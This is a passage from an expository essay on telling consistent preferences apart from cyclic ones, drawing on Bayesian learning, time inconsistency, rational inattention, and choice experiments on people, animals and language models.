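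Suppose each new topping is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to the agent that tries toppings. Its expected value is 5 before the first bite and either 10 or 0 afterwards, so tasting doesn't change the value on average. A Bayesian agent could easily dislike three toppings in a row, since the probability is 1/8. But the reader's agent dislikes everything it tries. If it knows this about itself, it can predict the fall in value, so it isn't learning. If it doesn't know, it should eventually notice the pattern and lose its enthusiasm for toppings it hasn't tried.

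The agent that keeps its topping fails too. Taking anchovy always makes it favour anchovy, and it can predict this before it takes any.

A market can pass in special cases. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal wealth and logarithmic utility, and bet on whether a queue will form outside the restaurant. Ann thinks the probability is 0.8 and Ben thinks it is 0.4. Each divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, so the market's probability of a queue is 0.6. If a queue forms, Ann's wealth grows by a factor of 0.8/0.6 and she owns 2/3 of the total. If no queue forms, she owns 1/4 of the total. Her share of the wealth changes exactly as the diner's belief did, so the market behaves like a single Bayesian.

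Wealth can also change hands for reasons unrelated to evidence. Suppose Bob has promised to give Alice his whole stock of peppers and mushrooms next year. Everyone can predict that the market will become more willing to give up mushrooms for peppers, but nobody will have learned anything about either. The traders could sign contracts now to allow for the change, which would make the market more like the single agent that Soares describes.

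The hungry diner knows that stew will be worth less to her after lunch, but stew at noon and stew at two o'clock are different outcomes. The test concerns how she values stew at two o'clock when she thinks about it at breakfast. If she expects to be full by then, she already gives it a value of −2, and her valuation doesn't change. If she isn't sure whether she will have eaten, finding out counts as learning. But if she orders stew for two o'clock every morning and swaps it for fruit every time, she is either misjudging how hungry she will be or changing her mind for a reason other than new information.

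### Reversals between a plan and a choice

The test is harder to apply to people who change their plans often but not always. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance. When they were unexpectedly allowed to switch on the day, only about 20% chose a healthy one. Many economists took this as evidence of time inconsistency, meaning that people's preferences about an event change as it gets closer, even without new information.

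Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could produce these figures. Suppose that on the day, each person has a 0.8 chance of feeling normal, in which case they value the unhealthy snack at 1 more than the healthy one, and a 0.2 chance of feeling gorged, in which case they value it at 5 less. Anyone who chooses in advance, without knowing how they will feel, expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.2 less (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2), so they choose the healthy one.

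If 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62% do, the share who choose the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%. On the day it is 20%. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. Strack and Taubinsky put the share who switch at 38%, but a fifth of that group feel gorged and keep the healthy snack. People's choices shift predictably, but the average value of the unhealthy snack relative to the healthy one is −0.2 on both dates, so the example passes the test.

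An observer who sees only rankings can rule out very little. Strack and Taubinsky consider options on a line, such as different amounts of work to do today, where an agent likes options less the further they are from its favourite. Suppose the observer knows how the agent ranks all the options in advance, and the agent is never indifferent later. The observer can then rule out a consistent agent with a correct view of the odds only if the agent prefers x to y in advance but is certain to prefer y to x later. If there is any chance that it will still prefer x, a large enough utility difference in that case can explain why it preferred x in advance.

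When the observer has seen only some of the comparisons, a longer cycle can also rule out consistency. In Strack and Taubinsky's example with four options, the agent prefers 4 to 2 and 1 to 3 in advance. Later, it is certain to prefer 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. None of these preferences directly reverses another, but together they form the cycle 2 over 1, 1 over 3, 3 over 4, and 4 over 2. New information cannot explain the cycle, because the agent would make the later choices whatever it learned. A cycle that combines choices from different dates is therefore evidence of inconsistency if every later choice in it is certain.

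Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type that found either pattern. They also show how much estimates of time inconsistency depend on assumptions about learning. In their example, someone plans to split a task equally between two dates, but on the first date does only 45% of it on average. The parameter β is the weight she gives to the future relative to the present, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean a bias towards the present. Under different assumptions about what she learns and how quickly effort gets harder, the same data give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17.

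Changes in people's circumstances or moods seem to matter. In a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, people's tendency to switch to unhealthy food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency to do so on another. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people therefore explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. They don't conclude that people are consistent, and they doubt it is a coincidence that most published studies find reversals towards immediate pleasure.

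Asking how much people would pay can make the test much stronger. Suppose a person would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.2 probability that she would pay $5 to get the healthy snack instead and a 0.8 probability that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy one. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one. A consistent agent with correct expectations would have offered $0.20 in advance, so her offer of $1 fails the test. The calculation assumes that she values a dollar equally whether she is hungry or full. Strack and Taubinsky suggest using payments that come much later, so that what she learns in the meantime is unlikely to affect how much she values the money.

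### Inferring beliefs and temptation together

An observer without such prices can try to infer the agent's preferences and biases at the same time. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model a person who discounts the future hyperbolically. She multiplies the value of something d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. On day 30, she will prefer the $100. Because she can be certain of this reversal in advance, new information cannot explain it.

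Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A Naive agent assumes that its future self will share its current priorities, while a Sophisticated agent predicts its own reversals. Their example is a walk to a vegetarian café that passes a donut shop. Suppose Alice, who is Naive, values the café at 12 and the donut shop at 8, and the café is six steps away and the donut shop four. With k = 1, the café is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, and the donut shop 8/5, or 1.6, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 8 and the café, two steps further on, only 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Beth, who is Sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

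The model describes an agent by its beliefs, its utility function, its type (Naive, Sophisticated or without discounting), its impatience k, and a noise parameter α. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility), so it acts at random when α is 0 and almost always takes the best action when α is large. The observer starts with a prior over all these properties and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does.

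Under the model, Alice's walk implies that she is either acting very randomly or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, since she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The same walk can therefore be evidence of temptation or of missing information.

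People also take both explanations seriously. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew everything about the restaurants, and saw it go to the café on two earlier occasions. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people saw one of the two walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common types of explanation matched the model's.

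In the experiment with the frequent visitor to the donut shop, only 54% of people thought the visitor preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points. The model gave that preference a probability of 0.59. A model without time inconsistency infers that the visitor prefers donuts, and has to treat the visitor's one trip to the café as noise.

More observations may not settle such cases. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of agents like Alice generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them. Even if an observer knew exactly how Alice discounts the future and watched her walk to lunch every day, he might not know where she would be best off eating.

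## Cycles in repeated choices by people, animals and language models

People offered the same two options twenty times often choose one on some trials and the other on the rest. Experimenters therefore record frequencies, such as A chosen over B on 70% of trials. Noise can make a cycle appear in these frequencies, and averaging can hide one, so we need to know which frequencies a person without cyclic preferences could produce.

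### The frequency bound

Consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A ranking without ties makes at most two of them true, because all three together form a cycle. Now suppose a person has a ranking on every trial, but not always the same one. Whatever the mixture of rankings, the average number of true statements is still at most 2, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

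The frequencies for the opposite cycle add up to 3 minus this sum. That total can't exceed 2 either, so this sum must be at least 1. With up to five options, frequencies that stay within these limits for every three options could have come from a mixture of rankings, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. With six or more options, the frequencies must also satisfy further inequalities.

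An agent that learns about a hidden state can reach the bound. Suppose the diner's three staff rotas are equally likely each day, and she always finds out which one is in force before she chooses. As before, the meals at A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her in state 1, 1, 3 and 2 in state 2, and 2, 1 and 3 in state 3. She picks A over B in states 1 and 3, B over C in states 1 and 2, and C over A in states 2 and 3. Each frequency is 2/3, and the sum is exactly 2. (This cycle runs the opposite way to her earlier one.)

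Many researchers use a different test, called weak stochastic transitivity. If A wins at least half the time against B, and B at least half the time against C, then A must win at least half the time against C. This suits a person who has one ranking and sometimes slips. It would wrongly count the well-informed diner as inconsistent. Neither test implies the other:

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Do the majorities fit a ranking? | Is the sum within the bound? |
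|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes, with ties | Yes |

The last row passes both tests, but a person with cyclic preferences could produce it if their cycle ran in one direction on half the trials and in the opposite direction on the rest. Failing the bound also doesn't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic, because they may be indifferent between the options.

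### When each choice comes with its own information

The bound assumes that all three choices are based on the same information. Suppose instead that what the diner learns depends on which two restaurants are open. Before choosing between A and B, she has a 10% chance of seeing proof that the state is 2, in which case she picks B. If she sees no proof, the probability of state 2 falls from 1/3 to about 0.26, and A becomes worth about 0.22 more to her than B. She therefore picks A 90% of the time and would pay a small fee for it.

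If she has the same chance of seeing proof of state 3 before choosing between B and C, and of state 1 before choosing between C and A, she also picks B over C and C over A 90% of the time. The three frequencies then add up to 2.7, even though she is a Bayesian with fixed utilities and a fixed prior. If she saw proof less often, the sum could be as close to 3 as we like. Doval and colleagues prove the general result that when an agent's prior makes it indifferent between two options, any frequency of choosing one over the other can be explained by some information the agent might have received.

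A prior that favours one option limits how often information can explain choosing another. Suppose state 1 has probability 1/2 and states 2 and 3 have probability 1/4 each. C is better than A by 1 in states 2 and 3, and worse by 2 in state 1. If the diner picks C whenever the state is 2 or 3, she gains 0.5 on average compared with always picking A. Picking C by mistake in state 1 cancels that gain once the total probability of such mistakes reaches 0.25, so information can explain her picking C over A at most 75% of the time. Like the limit on the share of CEOs who abandon their projects, this limit assumes that the observer knows the payoffs.

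An experimenter can restore the bound of 2 by giving people all their information before they learn which two options they will be offered. Each belief then produces one ranking, and the beliefs have the same distribution for every pair. Doval and colleagues show that one source of information could explain choices from several menus if and only if information could explain a single larger choice, in which the agent picks an option from every menu at once. To test this, the observer needs to know how often each combination of choices occurs.

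### Agents that choose what to learn

People often decide what to find out. Models of rational inattention, which economists have developed since the late 1990s, describe an agent that chooses a signal about the hidden state, gives up some utility to get it, and then acts. Such an agent has good reason to learn different things before different choices.

In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean gave two conditions under which some cost of information could explain such an agent's choices. To check them, an observer has to know the agent's utility function and prior, and how often it takes each option in each state. The first condition is that, given the states in which the agent takes an option, no other option on the menu would have been better on average. The second is that the agent could not raise its total expected payoff by moving the information it used in one choice to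 a second, the second choice's information to a third, and so on back to the first. This is a cycle of information between choices, not a cycle of preferences. It leaves the total cost of information unchanged, so if it raised the total expected payoff, the agent was attending to the wrong things.

The diner who makes each choice 90% of the time meets both conditions. Without any clue, she expects 2 from every meal. If she finds proof of state 2, she switches from A to B and gains 2, so looking for it before that choice raises her average to 2.2. Over the three choices, she expects 6.6. If she had instead looked for proof of state 3 before choosing between A and B, and shifted the other clues in the same way, each clue would have added only 0.1, for a total of 6.3.

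Suppose the observer finds that she did use the clues this way. When no proof of state 3 appears, B looks slightly better than A, so she picks B over A 90% of the time. She also picks C over B and A over C 90% of the time, which completes her original cycle. Each choice is the best one given what she knows. But using each clue for a different choice would have given her 6.6 instead of 6.3, so no cost of information explains what she does. An observer who recorded only how often she made each choice would miss this. He also needs to record the state in which she made it, to see, for example, that she picks A over B only in state 3.

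Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that if an observer knows an agent's information costs but not its utilities, the costs rule out only those choices from a single menu that need information the agent can't get. Across menus, the costs can restrict choices a great deal. For a class of smooth cost functions, the agent's choices from the largest menu often determine its choices from every smaller one.

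### Experiments on people

The best-known experiment on cyclic choices removes most of the uncertainty that these models describe. The psychologist Amos Tversky published it in 1969, using gambles like these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
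| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky suspected that people use a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, taking the larger prize when the chances of winning are nearly equal and the better chance otherwise. A person who follows this rule takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A. She learns nothing new between choices, so new information can't explain her cycle. Her cycle resembles the self-torturer's because both of them ignore small differences that add up.

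Tversky selected eight people from a group of eighteen because they seemed inclined to make cyclic choices in a trial session. He then presented each pair of options to them twenty times, and several of them chose cyclically. The experiment is therefore evidence that some people make cyclic choices, but not of how common such people are.

Slips of attention can also produce cycles. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C but makes the wrong choice with probability e on each pair, independently. The probability of a cycle in one round of three choices is

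(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

Suppose a person ranks three options and, in each round, chooses once between each pair. If she chooses against her ranking at random one time in ten, about 9% of her rounds will contain a cycle, compared with 25% if she tosses a coin for every choice. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of cycles until we know how often she changes her choice when offered the same pair again.

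In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied the frequency bound to Tversky's gambles and others, and found that mixtures of rankings could explain nearly all of their participants' choices. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that a mixture of cyclic patterns can satisfy the same inequalities, as the last row of the earlier table shows. He also questioned the assumption that repeated choices are independent. To answer these objections, an experimenter would have to study whole sequences of answers as well as frequencies.

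Who counts as intransitive can depend on the test. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) comment on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study that used a numerical index to identify people with cyclic preferences and looked for brain activity linked to those preferences. They argue that the index has no basis in a model of how people choose, and they reclassify the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model.

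The mixture model also helps to distinguish changeable preferences from cyclic ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose between five items in each category, up to 15 times for each of the ten pairs. Their preferences were unstable but still fitted a mixture of rankings.

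Other researchers have tried to separate noise from intransitive preferences, with different results. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) asked people to choose between states of health and allowed for mistakes in people's choices when analyzing the results. They found no substantial or systematic violations of transitivity. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna concluded from their experiments that the cycles came from intransitive preferences rather than noise.

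Butler and Pogrebna studied a paradox in which each option is likely to beat the next. For example, suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three dice average 5. Someone who always picks the die that is likelier to win will choose in a cycle, even though she knows everything about the dice. This is sensible if she gets a prize for beating the other die, because the outcome then depends on both dice. If she is paid the number she rolls, her choices don't fit any utility function over payments unless she is indifferent between the dice.

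Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have used response times to identify noise in people's choices. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the distribution of response times can show which option someone prefers even if she often picks the other by mistake. The researchers found that a sizeable minority of the cycles they could classify reflected intransitive preferences, and that no amount of random variation in utility would explain those cycles.

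The experiments support neither the claim that cyclic preferences are widespread nor the claim that all observed cycles are mistakes. Tversky's rule and the dice suggest looking for cycles that aren't mistakes in choices where people compare options one feature at a time or against each other.

### Experiments on animals

Animals have to learn about their options by trying them, and what they eat while learning changes how hungry they are. In 2004, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik showed that this can make consistent animals look irrational. Adding a poor option to a menu changed which of the other options starlings preferred, and earlier researchers had taken this kind of change as a sign of irrationality. But the change appeared only when the birds' energy reserves differed between the two menus. As with the diner who ate before choosing fruit, the observer had to know how hungry the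 birds were to interpret their choices.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) used a mathematical model to show that an animal can violate transitivity while maximizing its chances of survival and reproduction. The violations occur because the animal, like the civil servant choosing a post, takes its future options into account.

Hunger can make choices more consistent. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between foods when they were hungry, partly fed or full. One monkey, Ada, showed several cycles when she was full. She faced most pairs only twice, and a full monkey may hardly care which food she gets, so cycles like these could arise without any cyclic preference.

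A small experiment can also make animals look more consistent than they are. When an animal chooses between each pair of three options, six of the eight possible patterns of choices are transitive, so an animal choosing at random has a 75% chance of looking transitive. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, female fish were shown large, medium and small males, two at a time, and could spend time near either one. The choices of 19 of 20 large females and 17 of 20 small females were transitive. If every female had chosen at random, the probability of at least 19 transitive results would have been about 2%, and of at least 17 about 23%. For both groups together, the probability of at least 36 out of 40 would have been about 1.6%. The evidence for transitivity is therefore fairly good overall but weak for the small females alone.

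*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* allows for chance by comparing the flies' choices with 100,000 networks in which the direction of each preference is random. It also tests the null hypothesis that preferences are transitive, using a statistical program based on Regenwetter's method. With little data, this test would rarely reject transitivity even if it were false.

At least one animal seems to choose in a cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a complete cycle among three odours in a tiny worm. Differences between individual worms' rankings, which could produce a cycle in the group as voters' rankings do in the Condorcet paradox, did not explain it. The researchers traced such behaviour to how one odour changes the response to another inside single sensory neurons. The most likely explanation here is how the worm's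 senses work, rather than anything it has learned.

*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce and suggests that they can arise when an animal has different motives for different choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists examples of transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. It points out that choices between pairs of items can't show whether an animal prefers more of a good to less, so transitivity alone doesn't establish that the animal maximizes utility.

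### Must a language model have cyclic preferences?

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without getting hungry or tired. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way these models produce text guarantees that their preferences are intransitive, so we don't need to question them to find out.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It then outputs either the likeliest word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or a word drawn at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein imagines asking a model, in separate conversations, to choose between each two of three actions. He assumes that its probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to related questions fit together as if they came from one distribution over preference orderings. In his example, the distribution is:

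| Ordering, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first option in each of three pairs: A over B, B over C and C over A. With greedy selection, it therefore always makes these choices. If it would also pay a small amount for each option it picks, a money pump would work on it.

The probabilities add up to 1.8, which is within the bound that any mixture of rankings must satisfy. Greedy selection turns each 0.6 into 1, which raises the sum to 3 and breaks the bound. This has the same effect as a majority vote among the model's rankings, like the diner's majority rule over price, food and distance.

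But majorities often don't form cycles. If a single ranking has a probability above 1/2, greedy selection always follows it. If we picked the probabilities of the six possible rankings of three options at random, with every division equally likely, the majorities would form a cycle only 1 time in 16. Goldstein says that a model only needs to spread its probability over enough orderings to produce a cycle. A longer list of options contains more sets of three, so a cycle somewhere on the list is often likely, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose the options lie on a line, and each ranking places options lower the further they are from its top option. Barring ties, the majorities then never form a cycle, however many rankings the model spreads its probability over.

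Goldstein thinks that random sampling makes the problem worse, because the model can be exploited if it gives some probability to two different orderings. If it gives probability 1/2 each to the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, it always picks A over B or C, so it never cycles through all three options. But it might still pay to swap B for C and then pay again to swap back. A Bayesian might do the same after getting new information between the swaps, but the model has only made another random draw. Goldstein is right that this would be a mistake, though it comes from the model's changing answers rather than from a stable cyclic preference.

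Goldstein also discusses ways a model could avoid the argument's conclusion. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. Its probabilities could also be close to 0 or 1, or they could fail to be semantically coherent, for example if its answers about A and B and about B and C determined its answer about A and C. Goldstein argues that training pushes models away from both extreme probabilities and semantic incoherence, because either would make them predict human text less accurately. We can measure whether real models show these patterns.

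### Measurements of cycles in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) concluded that language models have coherent value systems of their own, which is very different from Goldstein's conclusion. It used a statistical model that gives each option a score and adds independent noise at every comparison. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) object in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that any such model treats cycles as noise around one ranking. A good fit would show that a single ranking predicts most choices but wouldn't explain the rest.

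Many developers use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and researchers have found cycles in these judgments. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which concerns long answers to questions, the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Ordinary errors could produce all of these rates. If the rates are shares of all sets of three answers, the formula e(1 − e), where e is the judge's error rate, gives 15.3% when e is about 19%. But the paper counts a set as testable only if the first two judgments form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the rates are shares of those sets, an error rate of about 6% would be enough to produce the 15.3%.

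The order in which answers are shown can also create a cycle. A judge that always picks the first answer would choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", even though it has no preference among the answers themselves. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) therefore varied the order when testing LLaMA3 models for intransitive judgments.

Song and colleagues avoided sampling noise by directly reading the probabilities each model gave to its two possible answers. They tested 20 downloadable models on Tversky's gambles and similar ones, using five sets of five gambles in six formats, for 30 tests per model. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

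Depending on the model, majorities fitted a ranking in 9 to 30 of the 30 tests. Tossing a coin for each of the ten pairs would give a ranking about 12% of the time, or in 3 or 4 tests, so all of the models did better than chance. Models trained to follow instructions had majorities that fitted a ranking in 24.4 tests on average, compared with 19.9 for models without such training. For the same gambles, majorities fitted a ranking in 78% of tests when the chances of winning were written as percentages and in 70% when they were written as fractions.

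Language models' choices formed the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts in 222 of 6,000 sets of three gambles, and the opposite cycle in 108. Independent errors around a single ranking could favour one direction, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove that the models use the rule. But Song and colleagues had removed sampling noise, and one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222 predicted cycles. They report that language models violate transitivity on these gambles far more often than people do.

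More models satisfied the frequency bound, with an average of 25.2 passes out of 30 at the lowest temperature and 28.1 at the highest. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and raising it moves every probability towards 1/2. Three probabilities of 1/2 add to only 1.5, so this makes the bound easier to satisfy, and Song and colleagues therefore don't count the improvement as a gain in coherence.

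They also tested something close to Goldstein's first escape route by showing 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices. Seeing these choices made the models less consistent. The average number of tests in which majorities fitted a ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1, and the number within the frequency bound fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions also made a large difference. Goldstein claims only that a very powerful model might use its earlier answers to stay consistent, and most of these models were small.

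Chawla and colleagues controlled for the most sources of error. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the items. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

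Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the answers. If it could, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They measured how far the answers fell short of this and compared the shortfall with what sampling noise would produce. The violations remained statistically significant for every model and area when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

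This rules out a single noisy ranking, but not several rankings. The well-informed diner, whose choice within each pair follows the cycle 2/3 of the time, would fail the test too. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models behave like a mixture of rankings, perhaps because they learn from text by people with different values. Such mixtures often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. Fitting the answers to the runaway-car questions took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for the human data, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. However, Chawla and colleagues' method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

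Different values can't be the whole explanation, because it also took several rankings to describe some models' answers to questions of fact. It took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, and 4.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives. These rankings are more likely to be competing guesses than different values. Gemma 3 12B failed the test on jokes, populations and half-lives, but one ranking described its answers on each topic about as well as a mixture of several did.

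Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the frequency bound to moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Five models read pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral value such as loyalty or fairness, and picked the worse violation. The stories covered seven values and came in six sets, ranging from more to less severe. The researchers tested the two orders of each pair separately, which gave 60 tests, and read the probabilities directly, as Song and colleagues had done.

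The majority choices fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 tests. Coin tosses over the 21 pairs of seven values would produce a ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so this is far from random. But only 13 tests were consistent with a mixture of rankings. Goldstein's assumption of semantic coherence implies such a mixture, so it was false of these models in most tests. Their greedy choices were still often transitive. GPT-5.2's greedy choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 tests, and in 6 of those 10 the model gave every choice in the ranking a probability of at least 0.9. Goldstein had argued that training would discourage such near-certainty.

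But the rankings were not stable. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or whether the choices formed a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of stories, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order. None of the five models wrote out any reasoning before answering, and writing it out can change a model's answer.

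When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its tests, four of the five models had a transitive ranking that also satisfied the mixture model, and the four rankings were almost identical. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single test. Averaging can hide violations because those in opposite directions cancel out. If the three frequencies add up to 2.4 in one test and 0.6 in another, both sums are outside the limits, but their average of 1.5 is within them. Averaging over the order of the options to remove its influence could hide violations in the same way, so researchers also need to test each order separately.
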